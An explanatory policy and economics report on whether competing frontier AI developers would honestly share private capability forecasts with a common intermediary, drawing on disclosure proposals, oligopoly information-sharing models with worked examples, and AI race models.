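# Will competing AI developers share their private capability forecasts with a common intermediary?

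## What would be shared, with whom, and for what purpose

A capability forecast is a dated prediction, with a probability attached, of what an AI model not yet built or released will be able to do. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, can best make such forecasts about their own models. One idea in AI governance is for competing developers to give these forecasts in confidence to a common intermediary, which would decide what to pass on, to whom and in what form. Whether they would share their forecasts, and do so honestly, depends a good deal on exactly what they would be sharing.

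Suppose a developer puts the chance at 70% that its next model will pass a stated threshold for cyber-attack skill within twelve months. Outsiders can estimate this number from the published scores of earlier models, but the developer's engineers have also seen unpublished results from training still under way, and its managers know how much computing power they have set aside and when they hope to release. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that companies already hold all of this because a large training run takes long planning. He adds that they might keep it to themselves because training dates and computing budgets would help a competitor work out a model's likely performance and cost, and the competitor might then change its own plans to release first.

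The 70% forecast is still too loose to settle later. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) wants forecasts of AI risk to be as precise as prediction-market contracts. He names five things to specify: the condition under which the forecast applies, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the place or population, and the model's required role in causing the outcome. His example forecast is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 a substantial contributing factor, if OpenAI releases that model before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. For the cyber forecast, the parties would have to agree which test counts, who runs it, whether the model's safeguards are on or off, and what happens if the company cancels the model. Everyone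 would also have to accept in advance a rule for resolving the forecast, that is, for deciding whether the event happened. Test thresholds are easier to resolve than catastrophes, and they come up more often.

### Forecasts and findings

Developers already report information that somewhat resembles forecasts, but a test result describes what an existing model did on a given day under given conditions. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, and the main American developers now take part in voluntary testing before release. Incident reports also cover past events. IFP, an American policy institute, describes a July 2026 bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety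 incident. The bill would also require confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models. These summaries are closer to forecasts, though they concern models the company is already using.

Test results and incident reports arrive once the capability exists, so whoever has to respond gets only the time left before release, or before someone else builds a similar model. A forecast gives them more time but is more likely to be wrong.

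Developers address their public predictions to investors, recruits and lawmakers. IFP cites statements in which the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic predict the full automation of AI research in 2028. Such predictions may differ widely from what the companies' own planners believe, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do.

### From developer to recipient

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reporting chain in most detail. The model comes from software security, where a researcher who discovers a flaw can report it privately to a coordinator, so that defenders have time to fix it before it becomes public. In the paper's version, a "finder" reports evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", such as government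 agencies, other AI companies and firms that synthesise DNA. Outside researchers can be finders too, but this is much harder with forecasts, since few people outside the company have seen the training results.

Different recipients could get different information. A government might see the 70% with the company's name on it. Rivals might get an aggregate forecast, which combines several developers' forecasts into one estimate without identifying who gave which. The public might get a rough range, or nothing. Aggregation hides less when few developers contribute. If only two contribute and the intermediary publishes the simple average, each can use its own forecast to calculate the other's exactly.

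*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the information by type. Only governments would receive details of how a developer trains and deploys its models, including plans for coming training runs. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. A forecast is hard to place in this scheme. The cyber forecast, for example, both warns of a risk and previews a competitor's next product. The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap and does not offer a precise line between them.

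The developer can disclose its forecast truthfully, withhold it or misreport it. Withholding includes both silence and a report that leaves out the important part, such as a note that "some improvement in cyber skills" is likely. Misreporting means giving a number the developer does not believe, such as 40% to put off scrutiny or 90% to make a rival think the race is lost.

Companies may hold back information for several reasons. O'Brien and colleagues, who interviewed 66 experts from government, industry and research, write that companies fear leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputation, and that a report could expose them to regulatory enforcement. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, add that a developer may not want to expose itself unless its competitors do the same. These motives are plausible and come from people close to the industry, but nobody has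 measured how much each one affects companies' decisions.

A developer can also avoid having anything to withhold by not asking its staff for forecasts. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some companies from testing rigorously. The prospect of trouble from an alarming forecast could likewise deter a company from forecasting.

### Why a forecast is hard to check

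A report is verifiable if the receiver can check it when the sender makes it. The sender can then stay silent but cannot get away with lying. Many test results are nearly verifiable in this sense. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer reports this, and the US cyber-defence agency verifies the evaluation for itself.

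There is no finished model against which to test the 70% forecast. The number describes a belief, and even the outcome is weak evidence of whether the developer reported that belief honestly. Suppose the developer really believed 90%. If the model passes the threshold, that result is only about 1.3 times as likely under a true chance of 90% as under one of 70%. A longer record helps, but slowly. Over ten unrelated forecasts of this kind, a developer that reports 70% when it believes 90% should see about nine events happen, where its stated figures imply seven. But an honest forecaster at 70% would also see nine or ten happen about 15% of the time by luck.

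Some of the information behind the forecast is easier to check. Belfield suggests comparing the expected capability level with the length of the training run, the computing power and the size of the dataset. Scaling laws, the regularities that link these inputs to performance, imply that the four figures should roughly fit together, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions. This test can catch careless or crude misreporting, but it doesn't catch a developer that adjusts all four figures together, unless the intermediary has its own source for some of them. Belfield also says that prediction from these inputs is not an exact science. It may have become harder for people outside the companies, who IFP says have a poor understanding of how models' abilities are affected by scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a key driver of recent progress.

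To avoid this problem, Abaluck would have an outside body run several AI systems that produce the forecasts themselves, using read-only access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasts would then not depend on developers reporting their beliefs truthfully, but developers could still hide files, so Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties for concealment. His plan also needs AI systems that forecast well. By his own analysis of a public forecasting benchmark, the best ones are about level with the median member of the public and still behind superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy. Inside information might make up the difference, but he says this still needs validation.

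### What the forecasts would be for

The most modest use of a shared forecast is preparation. Belfield notes that government testing institutes could have staff ready when training ends, which might even speed up the tests, and that cyber agencies, the police and schools could get ready for a release. In O'Brien and colleagues' cyber scenario, a finding made during training gives agencies and the developer an early start. They use the new model to find and patch weaknesses, and when a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have minimal effect. A forecast would let them start even earlier, but some of the preparation would be for capabilities that never arrive.

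Forecasts would also help developers time their safeguards. Many developers have safety frameworks with risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to halt deployment, or even development, if a capability of concern emerges before the matching protections are in place. Some protections take a long time to build. Belfield's example is the highest security level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which would require tighter control of hardware and software and more vetting of staff. A company that learns it needs such protections only from a test result may have to pause until they are ready.

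The most ambitious use of forecasts is to determine when rules take effect. In Abaluck's plan, evaluators forecast the probability of specific disasters within one, three, six and twelve months. If the headline probability crosses a set level, the developer must pause, and it may resume once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low for a fixed period. He doesn't specify the level, but says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action.

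A developer's outside stake is what it gains or loses from other people's reactions to its forecast, apart from any reward for accuracy. This stake depends on how the forecast is used. If a 70% forecast only helps a testing institute plan its autumn, the stake is small and the developer may even benefit. If 70% would trigger a pause and 40% would not, the stake could be enormous. Developers therefore have the most reason to distort the forecasts that are most valuable to regulators. Proper scoring rules, formulas that give the highest average reward for stating one's true belief, would have to outweigh that stake.

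### The main proposals

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published a fourth plan, this one for the UK, just after three AI companies had promised the UK government early access to their models. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone recommended a voluntary pilot in which developers would send reports to a small government team, ideally starting a month before training. Of the four plans, Belfield's is the only one in which developers would be asked for a capability forecast.

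| Proposal | What developers would report | Who would receive it | Forecast or findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Planned dates, computing power and data; expected capability level; whether the model will approach a risk threshold | The public where possible, home governments for sensitive details | Forecast |
| O’Brien and colleagues | Results of dangerous-capability tests, safeguards, computing power used | A coordinator, then defenders | Findings |
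| Kolt and colleagues | Test results, incidents and safeguards; plans for training runs and expected uses | Governments; experts and contributing rivals for risk information | Findings, plus plans |
| Mulani and Whittlestone | Test results, intended uses and computing power | One UK government office | Findings and inputs, from which officials would forecast |

Mulani and Whittlestone want foresight, but they would have officials make the forecasts, using computing figures and test results. Developers would then not have to state beliefs that nobody can check, although the forecasters would know less than the people who built the model. Similarly, IFP's 2026 recommendations are for companies to publish measurements, such as how added resources translate into capability, so that outside experts can make their own projections. Transformer's article *We need to know what’s happening with AI*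 lists forecasts themselves, along with benchmark results, among the things that experts want companies to share about their models' capabilities.

None of these designs comes with data on how developers would behave under it. No study has run the direct test, which would be to collect forecasts from several rival developers and compare them with what each company privately believed. The nearest real case is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which each company that signs is asked to estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far. Companies may take aggregate forecasts into account in these estimates, but the code does not require them to pool their estimates. The rest of the evidence is indirect. Economists have modelled rivals who can pool private information, and have run laboratory experiments on when people share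 it and when they keep it back. Other industries have years of experience with voluntary reporting, mostly of things that had already happened. There is also some record of what AI developers do when their own interests are at stake, since they have made public forecasts, some of which are now old enough to check, and have given certain kinds of information to shared bodies.

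## Economic models of rivals who can pool information

Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled whether competing firms would share private information. Most of these models concern an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Each firm learns something about the market or itself and can share it before the firms compete. A trade association that collects its members' figures in these models plays much the same role as an intermediary that collects AI developers' capability forecasts.

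The models come in two types. In Cournot models, firms choose how much to produce, and total output determines the price. In Bertrand models, firms set their prices, and customers decide how much to buy. Most of the classic papers assume that firms decide whether to share before they have learned anything, and that a firm that shares cannot lie. Both assumptions favour sharing.

### A worked example

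Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price is 10 minus their total output. Firm 2's unit cost is 1, and both firms know this. Firm 1's unit cost is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and only firm 1 learns which. If firm 1 is an AI developer, a low cost represents a strong upcoming model, which lets the developer offer customers more for the same money.

If firm 1 has cost c and expects firm 2 to produce q2, its best output is q1 = (10 − c − q2)/2. At that output, its margin on each unit equals q1, so its profit is q1 squared.

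Without sharing, firm 2 has to pick one output for both cases. Its best choice is (9 − average q1)/2. Firm 1's cost averages 1, so it produces (9 − q2)/2 on average. Both equations hold only if firm 2 produces 3 units. Firm 1 then produces 3.5 units at low cost and 2.5 at high cost, and earns 12.25 or 6.25, for an average of 9.25.

With truthful sharing, firm 2 can adjust its output to firm 1's cost. If that cost is low, the two best replies are q1 = 5 − q2/2 and q2 = 4.5 − q1/2, so firm 1 produces 3.67 units, firm 2 produces 2.67, and firm 1 earns 13.44. If the cost is high, the first equation becomes q1 = 4 − q2/2, so firm 1 produces 2.33 units, firm 2 produces 3.33, and firm 1 earns 5.44. Firm 1's average profit rises to 9.44.

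Firm 2 still produces 3 units on average, but it now produces less when firm 1 has a lot to sell and more when firm 1 has little. Firm 1 gains more in the first case than it loses in the second. Firm 2's average profit also rises, from 9 to 9.11, because it no longer has to guess firm 1's cost. Both firms would therefore sign an agreement to share truthfully, provided they sign before firm 1 learns its cost.

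Suppose firm 1 has signed and finds that its cost is 2. If it reports this truthfully, it earns 5.44. If it claims a cost of 0 and firm 2 believes it, firm 2 cuts its output to 2.67. Firm 1's best reply is then to produce (10 − 2 − 2.67)/2 = 2.67, which earns it 7.11.

| Firm 1's profit | Cost is 0 | Cost is 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 12.25 | 6.25 | 9.25 |
| Truthful sharing | 13.44 | 5.44 | 9.44 |
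| Firm 2 always believes the cost is 0 | 13.44 | 7.11 | 10.28 |

So firm 1 would agree in advance to pool truthfully and then want to lie. The situation in the last row can't continue for long, because firm 2 would soon notice that firm 1 always reports a low cost and would ignore its reports.

### Common conditions and private costs

The advance agreement in this example reflects a general result about costs. *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly* (Shapiro, 1986) studies firms that choose how much to produce and can form a trade association to share cost data. Under linear demand, the only stable outcome is for the whole industry to join, where "stable" means that no group of firms could do better by breaking away.

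Information about demand has the opposite effect. Suppose both firms have a cost of 1, and the price is 12 minus total output in a strong market and 8 minus total output in a weak one. The two markets are equally likely, and only firm 1 knows which it is in. If firm 1 keeps quiet, firm 2 produces 3, while firm 1 produces 4 in the strong market and 2 in the weak one, earning 16 or 4, an average of 10. If firm 1 tells firm 2 the truth, both firms produce more in the strong market than in the weak one, and firm 1's average falls to 9.44. Firm 2's average rises from 9 to 9.44, too little to compensate firm 1 for its loss of 0.56.

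Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*, proved a broader version of this for firms that each have their own imperfect estimate of demand. A firm gains from pooling only if its estimate is much worse than its rivals', and then the rivals refuse. Payments between firms could persuade them only if pooling raised joint profit. With two firms, that happens only if one has an almost perfect estimate and the other a fairly good one, and with three or more it never happens. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, also found that no sharing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no firm would want to change its own choice.

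Li (1985), in *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing*, finds that the only equilibrium is full revelation when the uncertainty concerns something specific to each firm, and no sharing when it concerns something common to all of them. An earlier version of the paper includes an intermediary, an "outside agency" that releases as much of each firm's demand information as the firm has agreed to in advance. The firms choose to release none. The cost of pooling shrinks towards zero as the firms' total information grows, but that is little reassurance in an industry with only a few frontier developers.

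Raith (1996) built a general model that covers nearly all the earlier ones. Currarini and Feri explain in *Information sharing in oligopoly* that disclosure can have two effects. It can inform rivals about the discloser's own situation, which helps the discloser because rivals adjust their decisions in response. It can also inform rivals about their own situation, which hurts the discloser if firms compete in quantities, since they all then expand in the same good market. News about a firm's own cost has only the first effect, while news about shared demand has both, and in Raith's model the harm outweighs the benefit.

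A capability forecast contains both kinds of information. Part of the 70% in the cyber forecast reflects how fast the field is progressing, for example how much capability any company can expect from a given increase in computing power. This part resembles a common market condition. The rest reflects the developer's own position, such as its data, unpublished methods and reserved hardware, and resembles a private cost.

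The worked example can also show what happens when news has both a common and a private part. Suppose good news raises the price that buyers will pay for either firm's product by s, the common part, and lowers firm 1's own cost by d, the private part, while bad news does the reverse. If firm 2 hears the good news, it changes its output by (s − d)/3, so it increases output if s is larger and reduces it if d is larger. Firm 1 earns a higher average profit from truthful sharing than from silence exactly when d is greater than s.

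This suggests that developers would be more willing to share how far they are above or below the general trend than their view of the trend itself. That is awkward for an intermediary, because governments also need to know about the trend. The two may also be hard to separate in practice, since a developer that has just found a better training method may not know whether its rivals have found it too.

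### When firms compete on price

All of these results reverse if firms compete on price. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, found that each of two firms competing on price does best to share information about common demand and conceal its own cost, whatever the other firm does. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, had found the same for demand when the products are substitutes. If they are complements, so that having one makes customers want more of the other, his results for both price and quantity competition reverse.

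An example with the same costs, but with each firm selling a slightly different product, shows why. Each firm's sales equal 10 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Without sharing, firm 2 charges 4, and firm 1 earns 24.50 at low cost and 12.50 at high cost, an average of 18.50. With truthful sharing, firm 1 earns 24.04 at low cost and 12.84 at high cost, an average of 18.44. The average falls because, when firm 1's cost is low, firm 2 expects a low price and cuts its own from 4 to 3.87, just when firm 1 has the most sales to lose. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) likewise attribute the concealment in Gal-Or's model to firms' wish to keep their prices from moving together.

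Price competition also reverses the incentive to lie. A low-cost firm 1 earns 24.97 instead of 24.04 if it passes for high-cost, because firm 2 then sets a higher price. A developer competing on price would therefore play down a strong upcoming model.

| Firms choose | Private news is about | Would they agree in advance to share it truthfully? | What a firm would like its rival to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
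| Quantities | Demand for everyone's product | No | Demand is weak |
| Quantities | The firm's own cost | Yes | Its cost is low |
| Prices | Demand for everyone's product | Yes | Demand is strong |
| Prices | The firm's own cost | No | Its cost is high |

AI developers choose both quantities and prices. They commit to chips and data centres long before they have a model to sell, which is like choosing a quantity, and later they post prices that they can change in a day. The quantity models probably fit better when the forecast concerns an AI model a year or more away, since rivals can still change their investment plans in response. But nobody has estimated how developers react to each other's forecasts, so the table's predictions are conditional, and which row applies is unknown.

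### Sharing only with those who share

In many of these models, a firm that discloses nothing still receives everyone else's information. An intermediary could exclude such firms, and Currarini and Feri describe how this changes the incentives. When the information is about common demand and firms choose quantities, pooling under this rule is profitable if ε/δ is less than 2/(n + 1). The number of firms is n, and ε/δ measures how substitutable their products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. The ratio must be below two-thirds with two firms and below one-third with five, so the condition becomes harder to meet as firms join, unless the products differ a great deal.

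Rising production costs have a similar effect. Kirby (1988) showed in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms* that if the cost of extra output climbs steeply enough, all the firms are better off when they share demand information only with those that share theirs. AI developers that have nearly run out of computing power may be in roughly this position. None can expand much on hearing good news about the market, so each loses little by telling its rivals.

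Firms may also prefer to deal in pairs. In Currarini and Feri's model, two firms can gain from privately sharing information about demand, even if their products are identical and they compete in quantities. This requires that the errors in all the firms' estimates be related. The pair then learns something about what the other firms believe and will do, while the others learn nothing in return. The gain grows with the number of outsiders. Firms would lose this advantage if they used a common intermediary, since every member would see the same information.

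### Misreporting

Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, dropped the assumption that firms cannot lie. His firms choose quantities, have private costs and can send each other any message they like. Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, restate his result in a short formula, in which a firm's output rises with its estimate of its rival's cost. In the worked example, if firm 2 estimates firm 1's cost at m on average, it produces (8 + m)/3. Firm 1 wants m to be as low as possible whatever its real cost, so it always sends the message that lowers m the most. Firm 2 knows this and learns nothing from the message, so the firms are back at 9.25 and 9.

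Ziv's remedy is to make the favourable message costly. In the example, suppose firm 1 can claim a low cost only if it gives up an amount F. A high-cost firm gains 1.67 by lying (7.11 minus 5.44), so F must be at least that much. A low-cost firm will pay up to 2.33, because it earns 13.44 if firm 2 believes its claim and 11.11 if firm 2 thinks it has a high cost. Any F in this range makes the claim believable. But even at the minimum of 1.67, firm 1's average profit drops to 8.61, below the 9.25 it gets from not communicating.

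The waste disappears if firm 1 pays F to its rival, as Ziv proposed. Firm 2's average then rises to 9.94. It could pay firm 1 a fixed fee in advance, and any fee between 0.64 and 0.94 would leave both firms better off than without sharing. Goltsman and Pavlov suggest that such transfers would look more like part of a cartel.

A regulator could unintentionally impose the cost F. Suppose reporting a strong model brings extra scrutiny that costs the developer R. If R is under 1.67, a developer with a weak model still gains by claiming it is strong. If R is over 2.33, a developer with a strong model prefers to call it weak. Between these values, the cost of scrutiny balances the developer's wish to impress rivals, and it reports truthfully. The range is narrow, and the intermediary would need to know the developer's profits to find it.

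In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard model of unverifiable messages, which economists call cheap talk, a sender can credibly reveal part of what they know. The sender and receiver want somewhat different things, but both want the receiver's action to depend on the truth. The closer their interests are, the more detail the sender can credibly convey.

Suppose a testing institute wants its level of preparation, on a scale from 0 to 100, to match a developer's true percentage forecast, while the developer wants the level to be 10 points lower. The institute initially considers every forecast equally likely. If the developer reports an exact percentage, it will understate its forecast, and the institute will stop taking the number literally. The developer can still credibly say "below 70%" or "above 70%", and the institute then prepares at the middle of the stated range, 35 or 85. A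 developer that believes exactly 70% would like a level of 60, which is equally far from both. Developers with lower forecasts therefore prefer 35 and those with higher forecasts prefer 85, so neither group has a reason to lie. Three or more categories would not be credible with a 10-point gap, and even two fail if the gap is 25 points or more.

Rivals have difficulty sharing cost information through cheap talk because every firm, whatever its costs, wants the same reaction from its rivals. Goltsman and Pavlov show that, under fairly broad conditions, no fixed number of rounds of conversation helps. Among the exceptions they give is the case where a firm might be so inefficient that it would produce nothing. Such a firm doesn't mind admitting this, so the admission carries information. An AI company that has privately stopped trying to build frontier models might be just as willing to admit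 it.

They also find, more relevantly for an intermediary, that a trusted mediator can sometimes make rivals honest without checking anything or paying anyone. In their example, both firms have private costs and limited capacity, and each reports to the mediator in secret. The mediator makes an announcement only if both report a high cost. A high-cost firm that lies still makes its rival produce less on average, but it loses the chance to learn what the rival will do. That information is valuable to a high-cost firm because it adjusts its output to its rival's, while a low-cost firm produces at full capacity either way. With capacity set at 0.9 units, firms do better by reporting honestly if each has at least about a 63% chance of being low-cost.

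The mediator can reward firms only with information, so the method requires rivals who are quite uncertain about each other. It would do little in the two-firm example above, where firm 2 has no secret. Goltsman and Pavlov suggest that the mediator could here send firm 2 a deliberately noisy message and copy it to firm 1 only if firm 1 admits to a high cost. But firm 2's output can vary only between 2.67 and 3.33, and knowing it exactly is worth no more than about 0.03 to firm 1. A successful lie is worth 1.67, so the mediator could tell firm 2 hardly anything about firm 1's cost before firm 1 started lying again.

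### Withholding

The sender of a verifiable report can mislead only by withholding it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom are known for arguing that this should not work either. Suppose firm 1 can prove its cost or stay silent. If its cost is low, it will prove it, since it earns 13.44 that way and only 12.25 if it stays silent and firm 2 treats its cost as average. Firm 2 therefore concludes that a silent firm has a high cost, so a high-cost firm earns 5.44 whether it discloses or stays silent.

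When there are more than two possible costs, the argument takes several steps. Suppose the cost is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, all equally likely. If every type stays silent, firm 2 assumes the average cost of 1, so the types with costs of 0 and 0.5 gain by disclosing. The average among the silent types is then 1.5, so the type with a cost of 1 discloses too. That raises the average to 1.75, so the type with a cost of 1.5 follows. Only the type with a cost of 2 has nothing to gain by disclosing. Goltsman and Pavlov credit Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura with showing that this unravelling leads to full disclosure of verifiable costs under standard conditions.

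Robert Verrecchia's exception applies when disclosure is costly. Suppose proving its production costs would cost firm 1 k, perhaps because it has to show a trade secret. If k is above 1.19 and firm 2 treats a silent firm as average, a low-cost firm 1 is better off staying silent, so firm 2 has no reason to read silence as a sign of high costs. If k is above 2.33, a low-cost firm 1 would stay silent even if that made it look high-cost. For an AI developer, k could include the risk of a leak or the staff time needed to prepare evidence that outsiders can check.

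Ronald Dye's exception arises when the receiver does not know whether the sender has anything to disclose. Suppose that firm 1, whatever its cost, has no proof to show half the time. A low-cost firm with proof still shows it, but a high-cost firm with proof can stay silent because firm 2 cannot tell it from a firm without proof. Firm 2 estimates the average cost of a silent firm at 1.33 and produces 3.11. The high-cost firm then earns 5.98 instead of the 5.44 it would have earned by disclosing. Currarini and Feri cite a version by Jansen in which rivals are unsure whether a firm knows its own cost.

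Dye's exception seems to fit capability forecasts well. A company has to know its current costs to run its business, but it can operate for years without writing down the probability that a future model will pass a given test. If a developer submits nothing, the intermediary can't tell whether it is withholding bad news or never made a forecast. Requiring every developer to produce a forecast on a fixed date would weaken this excuse, although a developer could then submit a careless forecast.

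Everyone also has to interpret silence the same way. A rival would take it to mean that the developer's next model is weak, while a regulator might suspect that the model is dangerously strong. If both get their information from the same intermediary, a developer with a strong model may stay silent to avoid scrutiny, even if its rivals then think the model is weak. Silence would then no longer clearly indicate a weak model or a strong one. Laboratory experiments can test whether people draw such inferences from silence at all.

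The argument from silence applies only to what a receiver can check. A developer could let an intermediary verify its current models' scores or its reserved computing power, and rivals might then think worse of a developer that refused. The probability a developer assigns to a future model's capabilities can't be checked in this way, so the most useful part of the forecast remains subject to Ziv's problem.

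### Where the models fit AI developers badly

Firms in these models sell fixed products. They can respond to news by changing their output or price, but they can't copy the discloser's method or bring forward a new product. AI developers can do both, and Belfield worries that a competitor might change its plans to release first. Developers would therefore probably be less willing to share news of their own position than firms in these models are to share information about their costs. In models of races, rivals can respond to news by speeding up.

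The models also assume that firms know how demand works, even where its level is uncertain. In the example, firm 2 knows how much to cut output if its rival has lower costs. No AI developer knows this about a capability that nobody has yet sold. An impressive AI model might take customers from rivals, or it might persuade new customers to start buying from all developers. The results are sensitive to such details. Goltsman and Pavlov construct a case in which firms can truthfully communicate some information under a more complicated demand curve, but not under a simple one.

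Finally, these models do not account for safety. Clarke ranks outcomes by the total gains of firms and their customers, and finds that society does best when firms pool demand information but continue to compete. Neither his ranking nor the firms' profits include the value of an early warning about a dangerous capability, or the damage that one developer's accident could do to the reputation of all. These could easily decide whether developers join. In the worked example, truthful sharing raises firm 1's average profit by only about 2%, so even a small concern about safety or leaks would outweigh that gain. A successful lie adds much more, about 31% of what an honest high-cost firm earns.

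## Models of AI races and the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities

Sharing forecasts could make AI development more dangerous, even if the forecasts are truthful. A developer that learns a rival is close behind may cut back on safety work to stay ahead. The oligopoly models can't capture this risk because they don't include accidents. In models of technology races, developers can trade safety for speed, and how much safety they give up depends on what they know about each other.

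### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals that team's safety level. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that affects everyone.

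A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is the team's enmity, which is 0 if it doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If μ is large, differences in capability matter more than giving up safety, since a team can gain at most one point by doing so.

Suppose two teams are racing, with e = 1 and μ = 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level s, and each has a half chance of winning. If a team gives up a small amount of safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the chance of disaster also rises by ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(2e), which is 1 here, so neither team gives up any safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

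If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e) or 1, whichever is lower. In this example, each team's safety level is half its capability. The stronger team always wins, and the average risk is 33%.

If both capabilities are public, the leader has to keep its score high enough that overtaking it is not worth the danger for the other team. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by e, again capped at 1, and the average risk is 42%.

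Public information can raise or lower the risk, depending on the teams' capabilities. If the capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.95 with private information, so the risk is 5%. With public information, the weaker team is willing to drop all its safety and score 1.8, so the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.1 without falling behind, and the risk is 90%. If the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.1, the risk is 50% with private information, because the leader has middling capability and fears a rival it can't see. With public information, the leader can see how far ahead it is, and the risk is only 10%.

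These are the average risks for two teams under the paper's formulas:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

With private information, risk is high only when both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as the range of capability grows. With public information, risk is high whenever the teams are close in capability, which becomes rare more slowly. Doubling the range therefore cuts the risk to a quarter with private information, but only to about half with public information. Public information is safer in the third row, where capability varies little and the teams are less hostile.

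Teams in this model use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Nobody can use a warning to patch software or prepare safeguards, which are the main reasons for sharing forecasts. These omissions are a reason to doubt the first column's apparent implication that developers should not even forecast their own progress.

### When the better team can lose

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) starts from the same model, with two states as the competitors, but allows for luck. The state with the higher score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where lead is the difference in scores and m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 2, and an 88% chance if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

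They find that public information is riskier than private information only if the race is highly decisive. The reason is clearest when two equally capable rivals know they are equal. Giving up ε of safety raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4, and winning is again worth s × e, while the extra danger lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(m × e), or 1 if that is lower. With e = 1, the rivals keep full safety if m is 2, a third if m is 6 and a tenth if m is 20. The two papers reach different results because the 2013 model assumes that the smallest lead decides the race, which leads these rivals to keep no safety.

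In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (e = 0.9, μ = 1.44), public information becomes the riskier case once m passes about 6. The difference can be small, since the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases for this example if the higher score always wins.

Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for something that works. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and was spending heavily and publishing less. Developers can forecast best when progress is predictable, but sharing forecasts with close rivals may also be most dangerous then, which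 is a problem for an intermediary.

The paper uses the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as its case of public information between close rivals. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority but sped it up after the launch, and the first American satellite was in orbit within four months. Such cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

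Public information is supposed to lower risk when rivals are far apart in capability, because the weaker one sees that cutting corners is futile. This may depend on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model of races between states, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version in which a larger gap makes the race more dangerous if hostility is high.

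People may also react less calmly than the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' choices depended on their position in the race and, most strongly, on whether their opponent had just played unsafely. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, but they suggest news of a large gap could provoke the developer that is behind.

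### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

Competitors in these static models choose their safety level once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, so information can also help them slow down together.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms may keep level with safety research, which the paper calls pacing, if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees a breach.

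Now suppose a firm's progress stays hidden for a time L, until it releases its new AI model. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond. If the danger is low, the firms race for any L, and if it is very high, they can sustain pacing for any L. In between, they can sustain pacing only if L is below some limit.

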